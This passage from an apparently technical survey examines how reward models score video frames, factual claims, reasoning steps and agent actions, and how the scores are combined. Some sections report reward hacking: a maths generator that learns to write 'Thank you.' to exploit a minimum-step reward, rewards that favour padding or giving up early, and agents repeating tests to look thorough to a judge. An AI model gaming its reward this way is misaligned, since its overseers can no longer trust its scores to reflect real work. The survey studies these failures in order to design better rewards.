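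Applying ImageReward to randomly chosen frames instead of the last frame reduced the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to ImageReward's focus on texture and text, since it has no information about how one frame leads to the next. Like averaging over all frames, random selection also favours repeating a good picture. Rewarding only the last frame leaves the generator freer to produce motion in the earlier frames.

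This protects motion the generator has already learned, but it doesn't measure how good that motion is. A flicker in the middle of the video affects the reward only if it changes the last frame. Zhang and colleagues report occasional inconsistencies in their videos and think a stronger reward model might reduce them.

In a similarly named paper, *Reward Forcing*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead use VideoReward's motion-quality score to weight each generated clip while a fast generator learns to match a slower one. The weight is $e^{2r}$, where $r$ is the score, so a clip that scores one point higher counts about 7.4 times as much. They report that the weighting increases motion.

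Direct training on rewards that included this score almost eliminated motion in the experiment by Choi, Guo and colleagues, but here the generator is also learning to match the slower model. If that model's videos contain plenty of movement, this may keep the generator from exploiting the score's preference for still clips.

### The case for scoring single frames

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking with Frames* that scoring frames separately is better for detecting malformed bodies and objects, such as a hand with six fingers or a leg that passes through a chair. These faults are visible in a single frame, and models that sample the whole video at two frames per second may miss them. Labelling frames is also cheaper than labelling videos.

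The REACT model learned from about 15,000 pairs of frames from generated videos. Annotators drew boxes around the distorted areas, named the faults and chose the better frame in each pair. Using video frames mattered because distortions in generated video tend to be blurrier and more fragmented than those in generated pictures, and models trained to assess still images did poorly on them.

REACT also samples frames adaptively. It first takes one frame per second. If all of these look clean, it adds the frames halfway between them. If some look distorted, it adds more frames near those. The final score is the average over all the sampled frames, so the extra frames give distorted stretches more weight. For example, four clean frames that score 4 and one distorted frame that scores 2 average 3.6. Adding two nearby frames that also score 2 lowers the average to about 3.1.

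The next table shows how often several models agreed with people's choices, excluding ties. The middle column comes from 500 video pairs that people compared for distortions. The last two columns come from VideoGen-RewardBench, a more general test.

| Model | Distortions | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REACT | 81.3% | 53.8% | 62.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 70.1% | 70.1% | 74.9% |
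| VideoReward | 55.1% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| VideoScore2 | 52.1% | 51.5% | 70.6% |

REACT was clearly the best at judging distortions. Much of its lead came from adaptive sampling. Without it, REACT scored 72.5%, only slightly better than UnifiedReward. Adaptive sampling works when a distortion lasts long enough to appear in the first samples. If those all look clean, REACT samples at an ordinary two frames per second and can still miss a brief distortion.

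REACT was trained on labels for these specific distortions, while the video models were trained to judge quality more generally, so the comparison doesn't show that frame scoring is inherently better at this task. A fairer test would train a whole-video model on the same labels.

In a separate test on 2,100 single frames, REACT recognised 87% of the distorted frames, compared with 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next best model, but REACT also wrongly flagged about 41% of the normal frames. Its list of faults includes motion blur, which may look natural when the video plays, so a generator trained on REACT might learn to avoid fast movement. However, when Wang and colleagues used REACT to choose training examples for a generator, the share of videos with noticeable motion stayed about the same, at 53.6%.

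On the general test, REACT's agreement with people was 13 to 21 percentage points lower than VideoReward's. Part of that gap may come from VideoReward recognising which generator made a video, since generator names alone predict 77% of the choices on this benchmark. But REACT cannot detect faults that appear only in playback. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting flashes and sudden disappearances requires information from several frames, which they plan to add.

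They also combined the two approaches by averaging the scores of REACT and UnifiedReward. A generator trained on examples chosen this way did better on all five VBench measures they report than generators trained with either model alone. Subject consistency, one of these measures, rose to 0.998, nearly what a frozen clip would score, but the share of videos with noticeable motion also rose slightly.

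### What a reward needs at each time scale

To detect malformed hands and other faults within a frame, a reward model needs sharp frames and a way to find the bad moments. Scoring frames individually can work well for this, especially if the sampler examines the video more closely wherever it finds a problem, but it can still miss a fault too brief to appear in any sampled frame.

A model needs neighbouring frames to detect flicker and sudden jumps, but it doesn't necessarily need the entire video at full resolution. A model that can take only ten frames could take five pairs of neighbouring frames, with the pairs spaced one second apart. Each pair would then contain both brightness levels of the grey wall. Another option is to give the model small versions of all the frames, or the differences between them, as in the repaired reward model from the motion ladder study. Pairs can still miss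 a flash that occurs between them, and shrinking the frames can hide flicker in fine texture.

Two frames per second may be enough to show the order of actions over several seconds, but the reward model has to learn to use the order of the frames. Training on shuffled clips can help, but if those are the only examples, the model may learn to recognise the editing rather than the mistake. The training data should therefore also include clips without obvious joins, such as reversed ones, and real ordering mistakes from generators. Reversal doesn't always create a mistake, because a clip of waves or a turning wheel can look just as natural backwards.

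A reward model needs some record of what has already happened to notice contradictions that span a minute or more, such as the broken cup that is later whole again. The *IsoVRBench* clips last only about five seconds, so they can't test whether a model would notice them.

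## Long texts and chains of reasoning: combining scores for parts

A language model can read an entire essay at once, so it should find a contradiction between the second and ninth sentences more easily than a video model notices that a broken cup is whole again 40 seconds later. But many methods for scoring long texts instead split the text into claims or steps, score each one and combine the scores, much as a frame-based metric does with a video. Like that metric, they can miss a defect when scoring the parts or hide it when combining the scores.

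### True claims in a misleading text

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how much of a model-written biography is true. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. People corrected the list and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported}],$$

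where $A_y$ is the list of statements in text $y$. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023. Splitting sentences made sense because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The method is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

In the notation used for video, $q$ gives each claim a 1 or a 0 and $P$ is the mean, so the order of the claims doesn't affect the score. The score also has no term for contradictions. If a biography gives two different birth years, Wikipedia normally supports at most one of them, so the contradiction counts as one ordinary false claim. In a biography with 35 claims, that lowers the score by about 3 points. If Wikipedia happens to support both years, the contradiction doesn't lower the score.

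Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that a biography can score 100% without describing any real person if it combines facts about two people who share a name. Llama-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both claims, but the Dick Hanley born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was a different man, from American football.

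Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. They proposed a corrected score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

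| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The correction reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, but worse at distinguishing between the people. Averaging the scores differently could not have revealed this, because the claims that mixed people up had all passed the check. The correction reveals it by changing what each claim has to match.

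D-FActScore handles only one kind of relation between claims, whether they concern the same person. It would miss the error in Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and the false "because" disappears when the sentence is split into separate claims.

A false order of events can go undetected in the same way. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. A text that puts the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence, even though every event in the text happened.

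Researchers built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model rewrote them one at a time, as if each had happened after the one before. At the easiest of four difficulty levels, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5% to 15%. Annotators who checked 200 of these false stories found that nearly all changed the meaning but kept the individual events intact.

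An evaluator then scores the true and false versions against the original book or transcript. The table gives the percent chance that a true summary scores higher than a false one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50.

| Evaluator | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
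| GPT-4o-mini, given the whole text | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore, which used GPT-4o-mini to check claims, did no better than guessing. The same model did much better when it read the whole text. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better at the task, but a better claim checker wouldn't help FActScore, because the claims are true.

DoveScore is the researchers' own method and also uses GPT-4o-mini. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and compares the order of the correct events with their order in the source. The score is

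$$\alpha\, S_E\, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, $S_O$ is the share of event pairs in the right order, and $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events.

This formula lowers the score when events are in the wrong order, but the drop can be very small. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all true, but swaps two neighbouring events. Only one of the 28 pairs of events is wrong, so the score is 0.97. The text loses only 0.03 even if the swapped events are the outing and the violence, which makes the wrong person appear to be at fault. This may partly explain why DoveScore did so poorly at the hardest level, where small errors in checking or sorting could easily outweigh the penalty.

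### Contradictions in long texts

An invented story has no source to check against, so evaluators look for contradictions within it. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts consistency errors per 10,000 words, to allow for differences in length, and finds that most models still make many.

*ConWriter* (2026) points out that dividing the number of errors by length can also make a flawed story look better. Three contradictions in a 3,000-word story are 10 per 10,000 words, but in a 12,000-word story they are only 2.5. The reader still comes across all three, and the extra length doesn't make up for a serious one, such as a murder victim testifying at the trial. A raw count, on the other hand, penalizes longer stories because they have more chances to go wrong.

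Checking every pair of claims soon takes a lot of computation. A biography with 35 claims has 595 pairs, and a story with 1,000 claims has almost 500,000. A reward model that reads the entire text avoids the pairwise checks, but it may still miss the error.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 such models on responses that averaged about 3,000 tokens (word pieces). In most tests, a model had to prefer one good response to three worse ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best overall score was 74.9%. Other language models supplied most of the labels, so the score partly measures agreement with them.

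Huang and colleagues also placed a single error at different points in responses of different lengths. The error's position affected whether the reward models caught it. Response length also affected the models that write out their judgments, but not the classifiers, which only output a number. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Rules for combining step scores

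Process reward models score each step of a solution, for example to a math problem. To choose between solutions, developers have to combine the step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into one number. The table applies six rules for doing this to three solutions. In the last row, the weak step comes before the final one.

| Rule | Formula | 40 steps at 0.95 | The same, with one step at 0.2 | 10 steps, nine at 0.95 and one at 0.2 |
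|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | $\sum_t r_t$ | 38 | 37.25 | 8.75 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t$ | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | $\min_t r_t$ | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | $\prod_t r_t$ | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t r_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Last step | $r_n$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The weak step in the long solution barely changes the mean, even though one wrong step can make the answer wrong. The product does reflect the weak step, but it also gives the faultless long solution almost the same score as the flawed short one (0.129 against 0.126).

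Length affects each rule differently:

- **Sum:** Every step with a positive score raises the sum, so padding pays. If scores can be negative, a long run of poor steps lowers it.
- **Mean and geometric mean:** More steps of the same quality change nothing, but easy steps dilute a bad one. Adding 30 steps at 0.95 to the flawed short solution raises its mean from 0.88 to 0.93.
- **Minimum:** Padding can't raise the minimum, but a longer solution gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If the scorer wrongly gives 2% of good steps a very low score, this will affect 18% of faultless ten-step solutions and 55% of faultless 40-step ones, assuming that the mistakes are independent.
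- **Product:** Every step that scores below 1 lowers the product, however good the step is.
- **Last step:** Length has no direct effect, but neither does any earlier score.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the product. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions and stopped at the first mistake in each solution. A reward model learned to predict whether a step was correct, and the researchers defined the solution's score as the probability that every step was. This follows from the chain rule of probability,

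$$\Pr(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{earlier steps correct}),$$

which doesn't require the steps to be independent. If each of 40 steps really has a 5% chance of being wrong, 0.13 is the right answer, and the penalty for length is justified. The penalty becomes a bias if 0.95 is simply what the scorer gives to any routine step.

The choice between the product and the minimum made little difference when Lightman and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Using the product gave a correct answer 78.2% of the time and using the minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted ambiguous steps as wrong, the minimum did slightly better.

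Multiplying step scores makes less sense when each score predicts whether the whole solution will succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that developers often create labels without human annotators by having a model finish a partial solution several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A step score then estimates the chance of success from that point. If this chance is 0.5 at each of ten steps, the product is about 0.001, because it counts the same doubt ten times. The last step's score is a sensible choice here, since it is the most recent prediction.

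Recent papers combine step scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for scorers trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for those that output other kinds of numbers. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but keeps the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. In *SCAN* (2025), a weighted vote worked better than picking the solution with the highest minimum. The vote adds up the minimum scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean and finds that its improvements hold across five rules for combining scores.

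Two rules for combining step scores can be about equally accurate and still pick different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared rules applied to the same step scores, using 32 solutions per problem. With a scorer from the Qwen family, the product and the geometric mean each picked a correct answer for 447 of 500 easier problems. On 500 harder problems, the product was correct for 372 and the geometric mean for 369. The two rules picked different solutions for 121 of the easier problems and 216 of the harder ones.

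Zheng also deleted one step from a solution, had the shortened copy scored again, and put it in the pool in place of another solution. This changed the selection more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 comparisons (seven scorers on two sets of problems). The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 comparisons. This is expected because removing a step that scored 0.95 raises the product by 5% if the other scores stay the same. Selecting by product can therefore favour a solution because part of its argument is missing, and a test that checks only final answers may not reveal this.

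### How steps differ from frames

A frame score depends on one frame, whereas a step score usually depends on the question, the earlier steps and the step itself, so it is $q(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ rather than $q(x_t)$. If step 30 contradicts step 2, the scorer has both in its input and can give step 30 a low score, provided it can detect the contradiction. The mean and the minimum still ignore the order of the scores, but rearranging the steps can change the scores themselves.

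However, the scorer usually rates each step without access to later ones, so a reasonable plan in step 3 keeps its high score even if the solution never carries it out. This matters little when developers compare finished solutions that all contain an answer, but in training the generator can learn to stop early.

### Step rewards in training

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, studied what happens when a generator trains on step scores. Reinforcement learning makes a step more or less likely according to the rewards that follow it. The usual method adds them up, so the credit for step $t$ is

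$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Their alternative, PURE, uses the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward,

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

In practice, they multiply each reward by a weight close to 1 for the lowest reward and close to 0 for the others. The ordinary code for adding up rewards then gives approximately the lowest reward.

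In one of their examples, a nine-step solution to a geometry problem goes wrong partway through. The first three steps consist only of thinking about the problem, and the other six are an attempt to solve it. The table shows the credit under both rules, with $\gamma = 1$ and the exact minimum.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
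| Credit by sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives positive credit to the three thinking steps and negative credit to every attempt to solve the problem, so the generator learns to produce thinking steps without solving anything. Taking the minimum gives no positive credit to any step in this failed solution.

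Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and the average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. When they used the minimum reward instead, the best saved version averaged 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from training on whether final answers were correct.

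Combining the minimum with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3. Most of the gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose only from about 45.4 to 46.0. The correct answers also helped by keeping training stable.

Without them, the generator eventually exploited the minimum too. Around training step 270, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The generator had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer detected no error in such a step and had no way to detect that no solution would follow. The same exploit would work in the geometry example, where stopping after the three thinking steps would have given a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70.

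A simple check on the ending can close this loophole. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. The reward was the lowest step score, or zero if the response contained no recognisable answer. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points. When the reward was the mean step score instead, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, even though the reward came close to its maximum of 1. Fan and colleagues explain that a model can raise the mean by adding easy steps around a bad one.

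Taking the mean or the minimum of the step scores can therefore work about equally well for choosing between finished solutions but give very different results in training, where the generator can change how many steps it writes and what kind.

Using the minimum score is harder to justify when mistakes can be corrected. If a solution makes a mistake at step 12 and corrects it at step 15, the final answer may be right, but step 12 still determines the score. A generator trained on that score could learn to avoid risky ideas, or to leave its mistakes uncorrected, since correcting them doesn't raise the minimum. Essays have a similar problem, because one clumsy sentence would determine the score for twenty good pages.

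## Step rewards and trajectory rewards for agents

A model can usually go back and correct a mistake in a maths solution, but an agent often can't undo a step such as emailing the wrong person or paying out money. For agents, it therefore matters how soon a judge detects a fault, as well as whether it detects it at all.

### Three judges and a refund

Suppose a shop owes a customer $90 for a broken lamp, and its support agent can issue refunds of up to $100 each without approval. The agent refunds $90, answers a question about delivery, refunds another $90, looks up the customer's address, and refunds $90 again. Each refund goes to the right customer, for the right amount and within the limit, but the shop has paid $270 when it owed $90.

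A judge's score for this run depends on what the judge receives. A step judge receives one action at a time, along with the task and the shop's rules. A history judge receives the action and everything that came before it. A trajectory judge receives the complete record after the run ends. In the notation used for video, they compute $q(x_t)$, $q(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ and $q(x_1, \dots, x_T)$, respectively.

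The step judge receives the same input for all three refunds, so if it correctly gives the first one full marks, it has to give the other two full marks as well. The list of scores is then the same as for a run with one refund and two harmless steps, so no rule for combining scores can separate the two runs. The flickering grey wall was the same kind of problem. A later stage could detect the overpayment if it received the refund amounts, just as it could detect the flicker if it received brightness values instead of quality scores.

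A history judge can detect that the second refund is a duplicate and, if it runs before the payment goes out, block the refund. A trajectory judge can also detect the duplicate, but only after the shop has lost $180.

The table lists other faults. "Yes" means that the judge's input contains enough information to find the fault, though the judge may still miss it.

| Fault | Step judge | History judge | Trajectory judge |
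|---|---|---|---|
| A single refund of $120 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A second $90 refund after the first went through | No | Yes, before the payment | Yes, after the payment |
| A second refund after a false error message | No | Only once a bank statement shows both payments | Yes, if the record includes the statement |
| A promised email that the agent never sends | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
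| A refund that the system confirms but never pays | No | No | No |

In the third row, the first payment goes through but the payment system reports an error. Given that error, retrying is sensible, and a history judge could reasonably approve it. A trajectory judge that marks the retry as wrong uses information the agent didn't have. That may be unfair to the agent, but training on that score could still teach it to check the statement before paying again.

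At the last step, a history judge has the same input as a trajectory judge, so it can give a low score to the agent's closing claim that everything is done. But it has already scored the earlier steps and can't revise those scores. A trajectory judge can give one score for the whole run or score every step with hindsight.

### What a sum of step rewards can express

Reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of Markov rewards, which depend on the agent's current state and action but not on how it reached that state. If the state doesn't include past refunds, every refund earns the same reward $c$, and $k$ refunds earn $kc$. No value of $c$ makes exactly one refund the best choice, because a positive $c$ favours more refunds, a negative $c$ favours none, and zero makes every number of refunds equally good. Giving later rewards less weight doesn't help, because a second positive reward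 still adds to the total.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that this limitation is general. They considered three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that pick an action in each state), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of the paper's examples has two states with two possible actions in each, which gives four policies. All are acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the second action is a refund, for example, the task is to refund at most once. Any step reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal, because if switching to the second action in either state alone doesn't lower the total reward, switching in both doesn't lower it either.

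Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can differ in value as long as they all beat the bad one. A small penalty for the second action then works, but it makes never paying the best policy, which is no use to a customer with a broken lamp. Suppose instead that the agent has to pay exactly once and always passes through both states. Let $V_{12}$ be the total reward for taking the first action in the first state and the second action in the second state, and so on. Then

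$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22},$$

because both sides add up the same four step rewards. The two policies that pay once can't both beat the two that pay never or twice, so no Markov reward meets even the looser standard.

Adding history to the state removes the problem. If the state includes the number of refunds already paid, the first refund can earn +1 and every later one −1. The totals for zero, one, two and three refunds are then 0, 1, 0 and −1, so one refund is best. If the state includes the whole record, a sum of step rewards can express any trajectory reward, because the last step can earn the full trajectory reward and every other step zero. The limitation therefore comes from what the state leaves out, not from adding up the rewards.

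Abel and colleagues say they set history-based rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that such rewards may be impractical to learn. With ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten actions.

For an agent built on a language model, the state usually does include the history. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as all the text the agent has produced and received so far. The limitation returns when a system drops part of that text. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this when its record outgrows the model's input limit, keeping the most recent steps and word-for-word copies of earlier ones that scored as important. If a judge worked from such a record and the first refund was missing, it would be no better than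 a step judge at recognising the second as a repeat.

### How well models score steps

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges of agents' steps. Five agents each attempted 200 tasks, such as researching a question on the web or handling a customer's request, for 1,000 runs in total. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). They agreed on 89.1%. The models received the complete run and labelled each step, so they were trajectory judges that gave step scores.

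The best model, a thinking version of Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. Part of the gap comes from how the annotators labelled errors. Once an agent made a mistake, they also gave −1 to every later step that depended on it, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. A judge can label many of those later steps correctly without finding the first mistake.

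Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and models often gave them +1. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of such a step may only become clear later. A web search, for example, is useful if the agent uses what it found. But the models had the later steps in their input, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

The average of an agent's step labels would be a poor guide to success even if every label were accurate. In failed runs on BFCL, a test of tool use, people labelled 64% of the steps as correct. The smallest of the five agents, a version of Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. A reward based on the share of correct steps would therefore favour agents that give up early.

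Step scores were more useful when combined with a verdict on the whole run. Fan and colleagues had five models choose the best of eight runs for each task in GAIA, a set of research questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks where the chosen run succeeded.

| Judge | First run judged successful | Highest share of +1 steps | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
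| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Combining the two beat the verdict alone for every judge. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 53 tasks, so the gains would range from one task to eight. A majority vote among the eight runs was right 49.1% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

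The rule about dependent errors also mattered. When the thinking version of DeepSeek scored each step without carrying errors forward, its combined result fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, a loss of seven tasks. Gemini lost three tasks, while the non-thinking DeepSeek gained two. Tracing the consequences of an error seems to help when the judge is good at it, though the numbers are small.

### Designs that combine steps and outcomes

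Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, reward agents that operate a computer through its screen. A run with $N$ steps receives

$$R = S_{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k,$$

where $S_{\text{traj}}$ is a score for the whole run and $S_k$ is the score of step $k$. Completing part of the task earns +0.15, an ordinary step 0, and a wrong action −0.15. Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that a longer run earns nothing extra for its length.

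Averaging also reduces the penalty for individual mistakes. If the refund run has ten steps, with one correct refund, two wrong ones and seven ordinary steps, the second term is −0.03. With only the correct refund, it would be +0.03. The two wrong refunds lower the term by only 0.06, which is small compared with a trajectory score on a scale from 0 to 1, so the trajectory score has to provide most of the penalty. Padding can still help a bad run, since ten more ordinary steps would halve the penalty from −0.03 to −0.015. To discourage this, the scheme gives −0.05 to detours and pointless repetition.

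The step term seemed to help in training. When Wan and colleagues trained an agent to use presentation software, it completed 33.6% of test tasks with the trajectory score alone and 38.8% with the step term added. Results varied across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a 5-point gain in one comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. They also tried adding each step's own score to that step's reward, which should have given the agent more precise feedback on its mistakes. Across six combinations of agent and software, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain.

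*SeekJudge* also defines some step scores by what happens later. An action counts as wrong if a later step uses its incorrect result or if it makes the final result wrong. A judge needs access to the rest of the run to apply this definition.

A judge that sees the whole run can still miss the important part. Wan and colleagues tested a small model as a judge on 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always gave it that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run lowered the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 68 to 61, but adding the same amount of meaningless noise did not lower it. The extra screenshots made the judge more likely to accept failed runs. Larger models may be less affected. *SeekJudge* avoids the problem by turning every step into a few lines of text and then examining individual screenshots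 when it needs a detail.

Some faults can't be detected from the record of an agent's steps alone. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) study agents that analyse data by writing code. In one of their examples, an agent reports that it has drawn a risk zone around planned roads on a map, and the program confirms that it saved the file. The zone isn't on the map, but an ordinary process reward model gives the step full marks. They call this a silent error because the code runs without an error message.

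The DataPRM judge receives the history and the current step, and can run its own code to inspect the data or query the saved picture. A similar judge with access to the shop's bank account could discover that the refund the system confirmed was never paid. None of the three judges in the earlier table can do this.

DataPRM gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a step with an error the agent can correct, and 0 to a step with an error it can't recover from. For example, an agent that guesses a column name in a data file may get an error message and then look up the right name. Existing process reward models often gave such steps low scores even in runs that reached the correct answer. The middle score avoids this, but the judge must predict whether the agent can recover, because it scores the step before the agent has had a chance to do so.

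On DABStep, a set of data analysis problems, DataPRM chose a correct answer from 16 solutions 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 29.1% for a much larger model trained to score maths steps. A version of DataPRM that could neither run code nor give the middle score reached 38.9%. Running code raised this to 39.8%, and adding the middle score raised it to 40.9%.

For training, Qiu and colleagues average the outcome reward with the mean step score. If the last step's score disagrees with the outcome, they replace that score with the outcome. This keeps failed runs below 0.5 and successful runs above it, whatever their other steps score. The agent they trained this way did better on two benchmarks than an agent trained on outcomes alone.

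Han and colleagues build the same separation into the reward for *SWE-TRACE*. Their agent fixes software bugs, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. A reward based only on these tests gives all successful runs the same score, even one that wasted a hundred steps. It also gives all failures the same score, and the tests may be incomplete or give different results when run again.

They add a rubric that lists, for each bug, which files the agent should examine, what kind of change it should make and how many steps are reasonable. A model scores the completed run against this rubric. With $s$ for that score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

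$$R = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail,}\\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if they pass,}\end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.7, failed runs score at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7. With this reward, their larger agent fixed 63.5% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 61.1% when they trained it on test results alone. That is about 12 more of the 500 bugs, and the agent also used about 10% less text per bug.

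The separation is only as reliable as the tests. If the shop's automatic check tests only whether the customer has received at least $90, the run with three refunds passes and ranks above every run that fails. The rubric could still rank it below a run that passed with one refund.

*SWE-TRACE* uses the same scorer on unfinished runs while the trained agent works. The agent proposes several next actions, and the scorer picks the one that makes the run so far look most promising. This raised the share of bugs fixed to 71.2%. Choosing among several complete attempts reached 69.9% and required about three times as many actions in the software environment.

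Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, add a level of reward between steps and outcomes. They divide a run into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug or testing the fix, and reward each stage for reaching its goal. Judging single commands can miss this broader progress, while the outcome doesn't show which stages went well. Part of the stage reward depends on a language model's judgment, which an agent could exploit by repeating the same test to look thorough. They therefore add automatic checks that can penalise a command but never reward one. One check looks for consecutive repetition, so it would miss the three refunds, because the agent did something else between them.

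### The case for judging steps

A low trajectory reward shows that a run went wrong, but not where. Working out which steps deserve the reward or penalty is called credit assignment. A common training method, GRPO, compares several runs of the same task and makes every step in a run more likely if the run scored above average, and less likely if it scored below. If the refund run has ten steps and gets a low score, the eight good steps become less likely along with the two duplicate payments. The good steps also occur in successful runs, so these errors tend to cancel out, but this takes more runs. Accurate step rewards could penalise only the duplicate payments.

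*AgentProcessBench* took a lot of human labour, so some researchers look for step scores that need no labels. In one method, Oh and colleagues compare an agent with an earlier version of the same model, and an action gets a high score if reinforcement learning has made it much more likely. They report that this beats purpose-built reward models at choosing among runs. Presumably the score reflects any bad habits from training, so if an agent had learned to pay refunds too readily, another refund would get a high score.

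*AttnSR* (2026) distributes the final outcome over earlier steps according to attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on earlier text when it writes later text. The extra reward for step $k$ is

$$s_k = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar R)\,p_k,$$

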